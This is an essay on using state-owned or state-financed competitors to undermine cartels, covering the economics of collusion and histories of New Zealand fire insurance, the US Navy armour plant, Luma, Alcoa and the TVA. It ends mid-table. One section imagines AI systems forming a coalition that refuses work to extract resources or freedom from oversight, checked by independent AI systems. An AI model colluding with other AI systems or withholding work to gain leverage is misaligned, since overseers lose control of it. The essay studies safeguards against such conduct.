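# Public competitors as a check on cartels, from state factories to independent AI systems

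## What holds a cartel together, and how a public competitor can disturb it

A cartel is a group of sellers that jointly restricts output or raises prices. Governments usually prosecute cartels and sometimes cap prices by law. Since about 1900, some have also competed with cartels by opening state-owned firms in the same market, financing new private rivals, or selling the product from public stockpiles. The hope is that one seller with different aims can disrupt an arrangement that depends on every large seller holding back. More recently, writers on AI safety have asked whether people could keep independent AI systems ready as a similar check on AI systems that act together against people.

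How much a competitor can upset depends on what was holding the sellers together, and economists have a fairly exact account of that.

### Why sellers collude, and why each is tempted to cheat

Suppose that three firms sell an identical product. Each unit costs 10 to make, and the market price is 100 minus the firms' total output. If each firm chooses its most profitable output given what the other two make, each produces 22.5 units, the price is 32.5, and each earns 506.25 per period. A monopolist in this market would make 45 units and charge 55. If the three firms agree to make that total and split it equally, each earns 675, while their customers get a third less of the product and pay about 70% more per unit.

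At a price of 55, though, every firm would like to sell more than its 15 units. If two firms keep to their quotas, the third does best by doubling its output to 30. The price then falls to 40, and the cheater earns 900 while the other two earn only 450 each, less than they would have made without a cartel.

Ulen (1979), in *A Critique of Cartel Theory*, thought textbooks had been too quick to conclude that cartels soon collapse because every firm can see that cheating is profitable. He argued that the textbooks assume firms clever enough to see that collusion and cheating are both profitable, yet unable to see that their real problem is preventing the cheating. Actual cartels spend money on preventing it. Ulen counted the NCAA, the body that runs American college sport, as a cartel because it limited what colleges could offer to athletes. It hired private detectives to check its members'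 offers and shut offenders out of lucrative television contracts. Limited capacity also prevents cheating. A firm that can make only its 15 units cannot cheat, and its partners will probably notice if it buys the equipment to make 30.

A cartel can survive an episode of cheating. Ulen quotes the nineteenth-century railway investor John Murray Forbes: "We can stand a good deal of cheating better than competition." But Ulen's history is mixed. Charles Schwab, who worked for the steelmaker Andrew Carnegie, remembered some price agreements that lasted a day and others that lasted only until someone reached a telephone.

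### The patience threshold

A firm that resists the temptation to cheat does so because it expects its rivals to retaliate. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, set two conditions for retaliation to work. The cheater must lose more from it than it gained by cheating, and the firms that retaliate must find it in their own interest to do so. In the simplest kind of retaliation, for which they refer to Friedman (1971), *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, all the firms return permanently to ordinary competition once any of them cheats.

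Whether that is enough to deter a firm from cheating depends on how much it values later profit. Let δ be the weight it gives to one unit of profit in the next period, compared with one unit now. A firm that keeps to the cartel earns 675 in every period, which is worth 675/(1 − δ) today. A firm that cheats earns 900 once and 506.25 in every period after that, which is worth 900 + 506.25δ/(1 − δ). Setting the two values equal gives the lowest δ at which collusion holds. Economists call this the critical discount factor, though "patience threshold" is plainer.

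patience threshold = (cheating profit − collusive profit) / (cheating profit − competitive profit)

For the three firms, the threshold is (900 − 675)/(900 − 506.25) = 225/393.75 = 4/7, or about 0.57. Cheating gains a firm 225 once and costs it 168.75 in every later period, and at a weight of 4/7 the gain and the losses balance. A cartel with a higher threshold is more fragile, because its members have to be more patient to sustain it.

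The four-sevenths threshold is easy to meet. For a firm that can borrow and lend freely, it corresponds to an interest rate of 75% per period. At 10% a year, the other two firms could take more than five years to respond and cheating would still be unprofitable. So impatience alone can hardly explain why cartels fail. Ivaldi and colleagues use the threshold more modestly, to compare markets by whether a given feature raises or lowers it.

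The threshold rises with the number of sellers, because each has a smaller share of the cartel's profit to lose and more business to take from the others. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a chapter of lecture notes on game theory, treats the same model for any number of firms. The threshold is 9/17 (0.53) with two firms and 25/41 (0.61) with four, and it approaches 1 as the number grows. It also rises, to 2/3, if the three firms set prices instead of quantities. A cheater who undercuts slightly then takes the whole cartel profit of 2,025, and the price war that follows leaves no firm any profit.

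Harsher punishment lowers the threshold. The MIT notes describe a "carrot and stick" strategy, in which the firms respond to cheating by overproducing briefly and then return to the cartel. A firm that refuses to take part triggers another round of overproduction. Suppose each of the three firms makes 30 units for one period after someone cheats, which drives the price down to the unit cost of 10 and eliminates everyone's profit. With that punishment the threshold drops from 4/7 to 1/3, so the cartel is easier to sustain than one whose members can only respond to cheating by abandoning it.

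Slow or uncertain retaliation weakens a cartel. When firms cannot see each other's prices, a firm that loses sales cannot tell whether a rival has cheated or demand has dropped. To deter cheating, the members may have to fight an occasional price war even when nobody has cheated. Buyers can exploit delay by offering large, infrequent contracts, which increase the gain from undercutting today and postpone the punishment. Ivaldi and colleagues give the example of the United States government, which bought vaccines in bulk to undo collusion.

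*An Experimental Test of Tradeoffs between Discount Rates and Number of Firms* gives a reason not to rely too heavily on the threshold. In its laboratory markets of two, three and four firms, having more firms led to more output and lower prices. But making the players discount the future more heavily had no visible further effect on collusion, although the theory predicts one.

### Collusion with and without an agreement

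The arithmetic can hold even if the firms never meet. Members of an explicit cartel communicate and agree on prices, quotas or territories. In tacit collusion, which can look the same to customers, sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement because each expects undercutting to be punished.

The law treats explicit and tacit collusion differently. Competition law usually bans explicit collusion, but firms that merely watch each other and hold back from competing may not be colluding in the legal sense. Competition authorities deal with tacit collusion largely by examining mergers that would make it easier. Tacit collusion is also harder to start, because firms that never talk have to arrive at the same idea of the right price, and differences in their costs or products make that less likely. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory can identify the collusive outcomes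 open to an industry but is little help in predicting whether the industry will settle on one.

### What a public competitor can do

A public competitor can disturb a cartel by adding supply, revealing what the product really costs to make, or credibly threatening to expand.

The most direct way for a public competitor to disturb a cartel is to add supply. In the three-firm market every extra unit lowers the price by 1, so the cartel must either accept a lower price or cut its own sales further. Harris and Wiens (1980), in *Government Enterprise*, considered the extreme case. Their public firm works out the total output at which price equals the cost of making one more unit, and announces that it will produce whatever part of that total the private firms don't. A private firm then can't raise the price by cutting back, because the public firm fills the gap. It does best to treat the price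 as fixed and produce until another unit would cost more than it brings in.

The scheme is robust when the firms sell an identical product, and even a joint cutback by all the private firms fails as long as the public firm can make the missing units. Harris and Wiens acknowledge that the public firm may lack the capacity to do so in the short run. They also found that when the firms' products differ, a coalition of private firms can upset the result.

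Revealing costs matters because outsiders rarely know them. A cartel can claim that its price reflects expensive materials or heavy investment. A government that makes the product itself knows its own costs, and it can learn something about the private firms' costs if their methods are similar. A public firm that serves this purpose is a yardstick, and the best-known attempt to build one is the Tennessee Valley Authority, the American government's electricity producer. The comparison is always imprecise, since a public firm may pay less for capital or run its plants badly. *Yardstick Competition*, an article in the *Tulane Law Review*, suggests that critics may have dismissed the idea because they expected too much precision. On this view, the test is whether a rough yardstick does better than existing regulation.

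A believable threat of entry can weaken a cartel before the competitor has sold anything. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two price-setting firms that face a chance μ each period that an outsider will enter and sell at cost. The patience threshold becomes 1/(2 − μ), which rises from 1/2 with no chance of entry to 2/3 with an even chance. It rises because retaliation can only take away future profits, and those may now disappear whatever the firms do. Vasconcelos's *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets* shows that in a growing market, the prospect of a newcomer can make collusion break down before entry, even when the firms could collude after it.

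Spare capacity does most to make such a threat believable. Ulen describes how a cartel can use it to scare off newcomers. The members keep idle plant, flood the market once or twice when someone tries to enter, and seldom need to do it again. A public competitor can use spare capacity against the cartel in the same way. If it would need several years to build a factory, its threat will have little effect on this year's prices.

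A new public firm changes what private firms earn from competing and cheating, as well as from colluding, so its arrival does not automatically raise the patience threshold.

### The forms it takes, and why its aims matter

Governments have used three forms of public competition. A public entrant is a firm that a government owns and brings into a market partly to change how other firms behave. A sponsored entrant is a private or cooperative firm that enters because a government or a group of customers finances it or guarantees its sales. A government stockpile is a store of a commodity that officials can sell to lower its price.

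Stockpiles, public entrants and sponsored entrants suit different jobs. A stockpile can add supply within days, but it runs down as officials sell from it, and it reveals little about the cost of production. A public entrant, once built, can in principle add supply quickly, sustain it and reveal production costs. A sponsored entrant spares the government the work of running a business, though its owners' interests may diverge from those of its sponsors.

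The risk is clearest with an ordinary newcomer that wants only profit. At the cartel's price of 55, it earns 45 on every unit, but if it expands until the others retaliate, it loses the margin that attracted it. It may do better to stay small or join the cartel, in which case customers keep paying about the same price.

Competition authorities look for a "maverick", a firm whose unusual costs or impatience make it unwilling to go along with the others. But a cartel can sometimes buy a maverick off. In the price-setting model, suppose two firms give next period's profit a weight of 0.8, and a third gives it less than the 2/3 needed for equal shares. The two patient firms can keep the third in the cartel by letting it have up to 60% of the market, which works if the third firm's weight is at least 0.4. Offering a bigger share of the profit should be less effective with a firm whose purpose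 is to bring prices down.

Economists who study public competitors begin with the firm's objective. A mixed oligopoly is a market of few firms in which at least one is public and pursues something other than profit. Poyago-Theotoky (2024), in *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises*, treats that difference in aims as the main distinction between public and private firms. In the standard models, the public firm maximises the combined gains of consumers and producers. Harris and Wiens expressly set aside the separate question of whether the managers of a real public firm do anything like this.

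### How this differs from prosecution and price control

A prosecutor has to prove that firms broke the law, which is difficult when they never agreed on anything. A public competitor can act without such proof. It changes how much private firms gain by restricting output, so in principle it can counter tacit collusion as well as explicit cartels. Harris and Wiens, however, designed their scheme for markets where a few firms restrict output independently, and called it an open question whether public enterprise had any role against actual collusion.

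To set prices by law, a regulator usually has to get information from the firms it regulates, and they have good reason to distort it. If the legal price is too low, buyers want more than sellers will supply, and someone has to ration the product. A public firm that misjudges the market can adjust its own output until supply meets demand. This avoids a shortage, though the public firm still produces too much or too little for its own costs. However, the government has to put up capital and run, or at least supervise, a business. Private firms that understand how the public firm revises its target can also deliberately hold back output, which raises the public firm's costs and leads it to settle for a higher price.

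### The parallel with AI systems

An AI coalition is a group of AI systems that act together to gain something from people. For example, they might refuse to work until people give them resources or freedom from oversight.

An independent AI system would be outside the coalition, able to do some of the same work, and answerable to people. Its main job would be to make the threat of expansion believable. If the coalition's members expect enough of the work to get done without them, they gain little by withholding it. If they withheld it anyway, the independent system would have to add supply by doing the work itself. It might also reveal how much effort a task really takes, which the other systems have reason to exaggerate. All of this assumes that the independent system would not prefer to join the coalition, as a profit-seeking newcomer might prefer to join a cartel.

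## State factories and state-financed rivals against trusts, 1900 to 1950

In the first half of the twentieth century, two governments and a group of consumer cooperatives set up competitors to challenge powerful sellers. These sellers ranged from insurers with an open price agreement to a single American company that made nearly all the country's aluminium, so not all were cartels in the strict sense.

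### New Zealand's State Fire Insurance Office

Most homes and shops in nineteenth-century New Zealand were wooden, so their owners badly needed fire insurance. The companies that sold it openly set their prices together. The *Insurance* entry in Te Ara, the country's official encyclopedia, traces the practice to 1868, when seven companies in Auckland agreed on a common schedule of premiums, known as a tariff. By 1893 the market had 27 companies, and in 1895 the insurers set up a national council to hold its members to the tariff. They had reason to want one, because an agreement is harder to sustain among so many firms. In the quantity-setting example used earlier, 27 equal firms would have a patience threshold of 0.88.

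In 1896 delegates from several fire insurance protection associations called the insurers a monopoly and asked for a state scheme. *State Socialism in New Zealand* (Le Rossignol and Stewart, 1910) traces the dispute through two failed bills to the State Fire Insurance Act of 1903. The insurers said that their profits averaged only 4 or 5% over a run of years, that any rate cut would cause a loss, and that no other company would reinsure a state insurer. (Reinsurance covers part of a large risk, so that one bad fire can't ruin the insurer.) Supporters of the bill answered that the experiment would be cheap to abandon, because a fire office needed far less capital than a coal mine and didn't leave the distant obligations that life insurance did.

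The state fire insurance office opened on 4 January 1905 with premiums 10% below the tariff. The private insurers responded within about a month, as part of an attempt to drive it out. They matched the 10% cut on commercial property and cut premiums for houses and furniture by a third, the deepest cut either side made. On 1 March, according to the Otago Witness' *State Fire Insurance* (1905), the state office lowered its premiums to the insurers' new level, and the two sides were again charging practically the same.

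The companies also tried to isolate the state office. They would neither reinsure it nor accept reinsurance from it, and they refused to insure any property on which it already held part of the risk. The state office would not cover large warehouses alone, so an owner who gave it half the risk could find nobody to take the other half. The companies also charged a higher rate on such properties. The premier, Richard Seddon, claimed in a speech reported by the New Zealand Times' *State Fire Insurance* (1905) that the boycott had raised warehouse premiums by more than 10% and had lost the companies their friends among the merchants. Seddon was not a neutral source, but it makes sense that the boycott would raise premiums.

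The boycott failed because the insurers in New Zealand did not control the world's supply of reinsurance. Le Rossignol and Stewart describe a rescue in which Seddon sent the office's general manager to England in September 1905 and obtained cover from Lloyd's, the London insurance market. The office was probably less exposed than this account suggests. The manager, Brindley (1906), wrote in his *Annual Report of the General Manager* that the office had reinsurance in place before it opened and negotiated changes during the year. The Times' *N.Z. Fire Insurance Department*, a London article of December 1905, also described the Lloyd's agreement for 1906 as a renewal. The new terms let the office keep more of each risk, but the reinsurers could withdraw at six months' notice.

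At a conference in Wellington in February 1906, the insurance companies gave up their higher rates and agreed to share risks with the state office again. The Taranaki Daily News' *Fire Insurance* (1906) reported that they would also accept the office's reinsurance, but Le Rossignol and Stewart say that the companies continued to refuse it.

The office had achieved this with very little business, with premium income of £13,127 in 1905 and £20,962 in 1906. The Times disliked state fire insurance on principle and expected the department to stay small, but conceded that it had achieved the government's main purpose simply by existing as an active competitor.

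The amount the public saved is less certain, because the figures are the office's own. Brindley's first *Annual Report of the General Manager* put the saving at £150,000 a year, and his second (Brindley, 1907) raised it to £200,000. His third (Brindley, 1908) gave £450,000 for the three years together, less than the earlier figures would suggest. The State Fire Office's review of its first twenty years claimed a saving of at least £4 million, or £200,000 a year. Saving £200,000 through cuts of between a tenth and a third implies that customers had been paying between £600,000 and £2 million a year. All the country's fire insurers took £1.35 million in gross premiums in 1918, after more than a decade of growth, so the claim is possible only if many policies got the larger cut.

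Brindley thought the new rates were too low. The office made a profit of only £1,567 in its first three years, and then bush fires and a large fire in Christchurch caused a loss of £5,707 in 1908. For a time the insurers' warnings about costs looked reasonable. In response to the loss, Jerram raised the reserve for unexpired policies from a third of premiums to 40% (*Annual Report of the General Manager*, 1909).

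*Insurance Against Fire*, a newspaper article, summarised the first official market statistics, for 1918. The reductions of 1905 were still in force, according to the state office's own review. Yet the insurers together kept about £169,000 of their £902,000 in net premiums after paying losses and expenses, a margin of nearly 19%. People in the trade cautioned that one year proves little, since a single large fire can wipe out several years' profit. Still, a margin of that size is hard to reconcile with the claim that any reduction would mean a loss. The state office by then had 14% of all policies and ranked second in net premiums. Its working expenses were 27% of premiums, against an average of 36%.

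Some of that growth came from the government's role as a lender. In June 1905 the government told everyone who borrowed from the state lending departments to insure with the state office. The private companies complained of coercion and warned that an office with captive customers could soon charge them monopoly premiums.

It is doubtful whether the office broke the cartel. From early 1906 it charged the same rates as the companies. The Ashburton Guardian (1905) quoted a farmers' leader who feared that the office would join the companies and put rates back up, as he said it had in accident insurance. (Economists later built formal models of public firms with an incentive to collude with private rivals.) In October 1906, the New Zealand Herald (1906) reported that people in the trade had approached the responsible minister about revising the tariff in the companies' favour, and that he had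 refused. That December, the Nelson Evening Mail's *State & Private Fire Insurance* (1906) reported a rumour of an agreed scale with some increases. The increases do not seem to have followed immediately, since Brindley recorded no change in rates during 1907.

In 1923 State Fire announced a 15% rebate at the same moment as the companies announced a 15% cut. According to the Auckland Star's *Lower Insurance Rates* (1923), the public was bound to see a connection. The matching reductions could have reflected either close competition or an understanding between the two sides. Either way, customers saved about £290,000 a year by the paper's estimate, of which State Fire's own policyholders received only £21,000. State Fire lowered the price the companies agreed on, but they kept agreeing on a common tariff for half a century. Te Ara dates the tariff's practical collapse to the 1960s, after other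 insurers outside it had entered the market and brokers had added to the pressure.

### The Navy's armour-plate works

Only three companies, Carnegie, Midvale and Bethlehem, could supply armour for the United States Navy's battleships, and pricing scandals in the 1890s had damaged the companies' relations with Congress.

On one earlier contract Midvale had underbid the other two, Carnegie and Bethlehem, which promptly offered to match its price. The Secretary of the Navy thought it best to divide the order because he feared being left with a single armour maker, and the law then forbade the Navy to buy armour abroad or make its own. His caution was understandable, but it weakened competition, because a company that can lose the bidding and still get part of the order has little reason to bid low.

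Josephus Daniels became Secretary of the Navy in 1913. According to *Origins*, an unsigned local history of the government's armour plant, he soon decided that armour companies would make reasonable bids only if the government threatened to produce its own armour for peacetime shipbuilding. Congress authorised a government armour and projectile plant in 1916. Bethlehem fought the proposal with letters to the naval committees of both houses and a collection of newspaper editorials from across the country. Charles Schwab, who had previously worked for Carnegie, also contributed a letter.

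Towns competed to host the plant, and Charleston, West Virginia, won with a gift of 205 acres. Clio's *South Charleston Industrial Park (Formerly Naval Ordnance Plant)* describes the site as close to railways, a safe distance from the coast and well supplied with water, power and gas. Charleston's citizens had raised more than $310,000 by subscription, mostly to buy the land. Daniels broke ground on 30 August 1917, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Cape Girardeau's World War I bid for a US Navy armor plant*.

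The First World War ended less than fifteen months later. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 then stopped most battleship construction, which removed most of the demand for armour. The plant became important later, for reasons that had little to do with the steel companies' prices. *Birch rod to arsenal*, Camp's history of the works, recounts that a White House conference in December 1940 used the plant as a precedent for building more government munitions plants. During the Second World War two contractors ran separate parts of the plant and made ordnance, some of it top secret. Its active role ended in 1945, and a defence contractor bought it in 1961.

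The claim that the threat of a government plant lowered armour prices before the plant existed rests heavily on the conviction of Daniels, the plant's chief advocate. A fair test would compare bids for the same grade of armour before and after the 1916 Act, allowing for the wartime rise in steel prices. The vote in Congress made the threat more believable, but the plant would still take years to build, and companies could see that a plant with no site in 1916 would not take orders away from them in 1917.

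### Luma and the light-bulb cartel

In 1924 the world's main light-bulb makers formed the Phoebus cartel. They traded patents, divided the world into territories and, most notoriously, shortened the life of their bulbs. EC&M's *Lightbulb Cartel a Dark Spot in Lighting History* reports that the average life of a standard bulb from the members' factories fell from 1,800 hours in 1926 to 1,205 in 1933–34. Manufacturing costs fell, but prices hardly changed.

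The charge about bulb life is debatable, because a longer-lasting filament gives less light for the same electricity, so a shorter-lived bulb can be the better buy. According to Wikipedia's *Phoebus cartel*, British investigators reported in 1951 that manufacturers had designed ordinary bulbs for a minimum average life of 1,000 hours since before the agreement. The simpler complaint is that prices stayed stable while costs fell, and this is the one a competitor could do something about.

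Sweden's Co-operative Union, a federation of consumer cooperatives, decided to make good light bulbs itself and sell them cheaply. It began building a factory in Stockholm in 1929 and produced its first bulb there in September 1930. Cooperatives in Denmark and Norway joined the venture, which took the name Luma. This was an unusually direct form of sponsored entry, because the organisations that paid for the factory also had shops in which to sell the bulbs. The buyers owned the business, so they had little to gain from an alliance with Phoebus that would have raised the price they paid.

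Wikipedia's archived *Phoebus cartel* says that the cartel's economic and legal threats failed, and that the Scandinavians sold bulbs at a considerably lower price from 1931. *A story from LUMA to LED*, a company history by Luma's successor, Aura Light, says that Luma made 4.2 million bulbs in 1935, a third of all Swedish production. That figure is the company's own. Luma was also selling in Norway by then, so its share of the bulbs bought in Sweden could have differed from its share of production.

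The phrase "considerably lower" doesn't show how far Phoebus members cut their own prices in response to Luma. Without a price series for the same bulb before and after 1931, nobody can tell how much of the benefit went to people who switched to Luma and how much to those who stayed with the older brands. But for State Fire, the dates and sizes of the incumbents' cuts are on record.

Luma also deserves little credit for the cartel's wider troubles. EC&M reports worldwide sales of 420.8 million bulbs in 1930–31, about a hundred times Luma's output in 1935. Electronic Design, a trade magazine, gives other reasons for the decline. Sales fell by more than 20% between 1930 and 1933, the members quarrelled, and the basic patents of the American manufacturer General Electric expired in 1929, 1930 and 1933. The Second World War then made coordination impossible, and the cartel agreement, which was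 meant to run until 1955, ended in 1940, or in 1939 according to Aura Light. Luma outlived the cartel and, by its own account, was the only company making bulbs in Sweden during the war.

### Aluminium and the war plants

The Aluminum Company of America, or Alcoa, did not need a cartel in its home market. An appeals court found that it controlled more than 90% of the market for primary aluminium, the metal that comes straight from a smelter, according to a later opinion in *United States v. Aluminum Company* (1957). The government had spent years trying to break that position in court before it gained factories through rearmament that it could use against Alcoa.

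In 1941 the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lending agency, arranged $250 million for new aluminium plants. Time's *More Aluminum* reported that the government would own the plants and that Alcoa, Reynolds Metals and Bohn Aluminum & Brass would run them. The agency had already lent money to Reynolds, until then a maker of foil and other products, to build two plants of its own and compete with Alcoa. The government wanted metal for the war, and Alcoa designed and operated much of the new capacity. But the government now owned a large part of the industry and would have to decide what to do with it when the war ended.

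The appeals court took account of this when it ruled on 12 March 1945 that Alcoa had illegally monopolised the market. It ordered no remedy because, as the federal district court in New York later explained in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (S.D.N.Y. 1950), nobody could yet tell what the industry would look like once the government had disposed of its plants. *Second break-up*, a chapter of Hanners's history of the industry (2017), describes officials who had fought Alcoa for a decade and saw the surplus plants as a chance to introduce competition at last.

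Stuart Symington, the official in charge of surplus property, spent three months threatening Alcoa with subsidised competition, but his first deal contained no explicit subsidy. Time reported that Reynolds leased two plants in Arkansas for five years. One was the country's largest producer of alumina, the refined ore that smelters turn into aluminium. The other was a smelter that had cost $29 million to build, for which Reynolds would pay between $535,000 and $1.07 million a year, or roughly 2 to 4% of the construction cost.

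Henry Kaiser's company paid $36 million to buy outright an alumina works, a smelter and a rolling mill that had cost $90 million, according to Time's *Aluminum Kaiser Buys*. The 60% discount can't all count as a subsidy, since wartime plants are expensive to build and may be worth much less in peacetime. But the low price let a newcomer start with the whole chain of production for a fraction of the usual investment.

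Kaiser could now make 130,000 tons of primary aluminium a year and Reynolds 190,000, though neither had made any before the war. Alcoa was left with about half of the country's capacity, Reynolds with roughly 30% and Kaiser with 20%. In 1950 the S.D.N.Y. district court declined to break Alcoa up, but according to its 1957 opinion, it kept the power to reconsider for five years.

This entry changed market shares more than any other described here, but its effect on prices is harder to judge. The state had created private rivals and withdrawn, and those rivals had the same profit motive as Alcoa. Replacing one producer with three made both competition and collusion possible. For several years after 1950 it would have been hard to tell which had happened, because the Korean War brought price controls and large government orders for all three companies.

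### Size, timing, inputs and politics

Market share is a poor guide to what these entrants achieved. State Fire moved premiums nationwide in its first weeks, when it had hardly any customers. An insurer with reserves and reinsurance can take on more business quickly, so rivals had to respond to what State Fire might sell the following month. A lamp factory or a smelter can sell only what it makes, so Luma had to raise its output to millions of bulbs a year, and it took half of American smelting capacity to give Alcoa serious rivals.

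The insurers' reaction also made the office look stronger than it was. They cut their rates to punish it, when they could have kept them and lost a little business. Because they could not easily charge one householder less than the next, all their customers got the lower rates. A small public competitor may therefore do most good when the incumbents overreact, but a government can't count on that.

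The armour works was a weak threat because Daniels still had to persuade Congress, find a site and build it, while the companies went on supplying the Navy. The aluminium plants were a strong threat because by 1945 they were already built and the public had paid for them, so Alcoa could not hope that the money would run out before they opened. Luma had the good luck to start up just as the slump and expiring patents were weakening Phoebus anyway, which makes its own effect hard to judge.

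An incumbent's best defence was to withhold something the newcomer needed and could not make for itself. State Fire needed reinsurance, and it survived because Lloyd's of London sold it the cover that local companies refused to provide. If Lloyd's had joined the boycott, State Fire could have insured only small properties, and the Christchurch fire might well have put it out of business. Reynolds and Kaiser received alumina works along with their smelters, so they did not have to buy their main raw material from Alcoa. Luma had its own shops, so a cartel could not have kept its bulbs off the shelves by putting pressure on retailers.

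A public competitor's survival depended partly on who wanted to keep it. Seddon's party won the election of 1905 with a promise to maintain the insurance office, and tens of thousands of policyholders came to have a direct interest in it. The office cost taxpayers almost nothing, since it borrowed just £2,000 from the Treasury and repaid it in 1913. By 1960, according to Te Ara's older encyclopedia, it was paying tax and had the largest premium income in general insurance. The armour works had one customer, the Navy, whose need for armour depended on treaties and wars. Once the government had sold its aluminium plants, it had no factory with which to add supply if the three companies raised their prices together. When it objected to a price increase in 1965, it had to use its stockpile.

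## The Tennessee Valley Authority as a yardstick, from 1932

Franklin Roosevelt was Assistant Secretary of the Navy when Josephus Daniels threatened the armour companies with a government plant. In 1932, as a presidential candidate, he proposed using government dams in much the same way against private electricity companies. The main test of the idea was the federal Tennessee Valley Authority.

### Monopolies with distant owners

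Unlike New Zealand's fire insurers, an electricity company was usually the only supplier in its town, because a second set of poles and wires would have cost a great deal without reaching anyone new. It had no cartel partners who might cheat, so the patience threshold doesn't apply to it. A newcomer couldn't bring the price down by offering a little extra power, because it had no wires to the houses. To lower the price, the newcomer had to take over the town's supply or make the company fear that it would.

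State commissions were supposed to keep these local monopolies' rates reasonable, but the real owners were often in another state. A holding company owns controlling shares in other companies. If half the shares are enough for control, an investor can control a local utility through a chain of two holding companies with an eighth of the utility's share capital. Smithsonian Magazine's *Here’s How FDR Explained Making Electricity Public* reports that ten large holding companies owned 75% of the industry by 1930.

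Neuburger (2024), in *Power and Politics in the Tennessee Valley*, traces the valley's four private utilities to two national holding companies, Commonwealth & Southern and Electric Bond & Share. The utilities had mostly ignored the countryside. Fewer than 1% of the valley's farms had electricity in 1929, compared with about 10% of farms nationally in 1930.

### The yardstick and the birch rod

In his September 1932 *Campaign Address in Portland, Oregon on Public Utilities*, Roosevelt (1932) complained that utility companies had often picked their own regulators, and accused them of overstating their capital. A utility's permitted profit depended on how much capital it claimed to have invested. Roosevelt quoted Senator George Norris, who had added up $520 million in overstatements from a still unfinished federal investigation. At a 6% return, that alone would have cost customers about $31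 million a year.

Most of Roosevelt's remedies were ordinary regulation, including public accounts, federal control of holding companies, and rates based on the money investors had actually put in. He did not want the government to own every utility. But he doubted that inspection could always get a fair deal from a monopoly, so he said that any dissatisfied community should have the right to vote for a service of its own. He compared this right to a "birch rod" in the cupboard, to be used only when scolding a child had failed. He said government power projects on the St. Lawrence, Tennessee, Colorado and Columbia rivers would each be "a national yardstick to prevent extortion against the public".

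A public plant is useful as a yardstick only if it is operating and its costs are comparable with a private company's. The birch rod in the cupboard is the threat of setting up such a plant. It can work without an accurate cost comparison, but the company must believe that voters would carry it out. Roosevelt conflated the two when he argued that a community's power to "create a yardstick of its own" would usually guarantee low rates, because that argument relies on the threat.

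### Half-price electricity

Congress created the Authority in May 1933 to take over Wilson Dam and two nitrate plants, which the government had built at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, for the First World War. Congress told the three directors to improve navigation, control floods and develop the region. They could also sell surplus power, giving preference to towns and cooperatives.

The directors disagreed about what the power was for. According to Neuburger, Arthur Morgan, the chairman, wanted cheap electricity whoever supplied it, while David Lilienthal saw a fight to the death between public and private power. Lilienthal won, and Financial History (2022) reports that he insisted on publishing a power policy in August 1933 before discussing any agreement with Commonwealth & Southern. The policy declared electricity "a public business" and put the public interest ahead of any harm to private companies.

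The Authority published its first rates in September, at about half the usual national price. It had too few customers to cover its costs at those rates, which is why Neuburger describes them as promotional. Lilienthal's economists were betting that cheap power would increase demand. A household that uses 600 units a year at 5 cents pays $30. If the price halves and the household doubles its use, it still pays $30, and the supplier must generate another 600 units. That costs very little at a dam where the water would otherwise go to waste.

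Accounts differ on how much evidence went into the first rates. Neuburger gives two. The Twentieth Century Fund, a research foundation, wrote in the 1940s that the Authority had used operating data from Wilson Dam, the results of low rates at public plants such as Tacoma's, and a three-year study of distribution costs in New York. The historian Thomas McCraw described qualified economists who took short cuts, disagreed over details and finished in a hurry, relying largely on intuition. The accounts are compatible, because even with good data from Tacoma, nobody could have known how much electricity farmers in Alabama would buy. Either way, the yardstick in 1933 was a forecast of what power could cost if people used much more of it.

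The forecast was largely accurate. From 1933 to 1936, annual electricity use doubled in most of the limited areas that the Authority served, according to Financial History. Private companies nearby, including Alabama Power and Tennessee Electric Power, cut their rates by an average of 30%, and their customers also used more. If those companies' rates had started near the national level, they would still have been 40% higher than the Authority's after the cut.

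The Authority was tiny when this happened. Norris and Wheeler dams came into service only in the autumn of 1936. Even in the year to mid-1937 it had 32 towns and cooperatives and nine industrial customers, and took in $1.68 million. (The magazine gives sales of 731,600 kilowatt-hours, which must be in thousands, since otherwise each unit would have cost $2.30. Read that way, the average wholesale price was about 0.23 cents.)

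### From the courts to the sale of 1939

The private companies fought the Authority mainly in court. In February 1935 a federal judge in Alabama ruled its power business unconstitutional because he saw no real connection between a growing electricity company and navigation or defence. Higher courts reversed him. Meanwhile Congress rewrote the law to say that the dams were primarily for navigation and flood control and would generate power as far as those purposes allowed.

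That wording protected the Authority from constitutional challenge. It also helped with the accounts. If a dam was built mainly for navigation and flood control, the Authority's accountants could reasonably assign much of its cost to those purposes, and the power would look cheaper.

Wendell Willkie led the opposition as president of Commonwealth & Southern. He was also fighting for the company's existence, since Roosevelt had asked Congress in January 1935 to abolish "the evil of holding companies", as HistoryNet quotes him. The private utilities complained in a second lawsuit that the Authority was using extremely low rates to drive them out of business. They won an injunction against some of its operations in December 1936, but an appeals court lifted it in January 1938. In *Tennessee Electric Power Co. v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (1938), a district court accepted that the dams formed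 a single multipurpose system and that selling their power helped to repay the cost.

After the companies lost their case, they decided to sell. On 15 August 1939 the Authority and local public agencies paid $78.6 million for the properties of Tennessee Electric Power, a Commonwealth & Southern subsidiary. The sale left much of Tennessee with no private power company to compare with the Authority.

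### What half a dam does to a price

The argument over whether the yardstick was fair was mostly about accounting. A dam can hold back floods, deepen a river for barges and generate power, and most of its concrete serves all three purposes.

Suppose a dam costs $40 million and generates 400 million units of electricity a year. If interest and wear come to 6% a year, the capital costs $2.4 million annually, or 0.6 cents for each unit sold. If the accountants charge half of the dam to navigation and flood control, electricity sales have to recover only $1.2 million, or 0.3 cents a unit. This accounting choice halves the capital cost per unit without making the dam cheaper to build or better run.

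If running costs add 0.1 cents a unit, and the public owner can borrow more cheaply, so that its annual charge is 4%, it needs 0.3 cents a unit in all. A private company that charged the full cost of the same dam to power and paid taxes of 0.1 cents a unit would need 0.8 cents. These figures are invented and cover only power at the dam. A household's bill also covers local wires, meters and staff, so the percentage gap between household bills is smaller.

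Congress had told the directors to divide the cost of the original plants among flood control, navigation, fertiliser, national defence and power, a duty that survives in the United States Code's *Allocation and charge of value and cost of plants to particular objects*. The Authority considered thirteen methods, the last of which was called the "judgment method", and settled on a comparison with hypothetical single-purpose systems. For each purpose, its engineers estimated what a separate system would cost, up to the value of its benefits, and subtracted the cost of existing equipment that served only that purpose, such as locks or generators. They then divided the shared cost roughly in proportion to what was left.

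By June 1945 the Authority had sixteen multipurpose dams, which had cost $562.8 million. Of this, $345.6 million was shared cost. The sums, in millions of dollars, were as follows:

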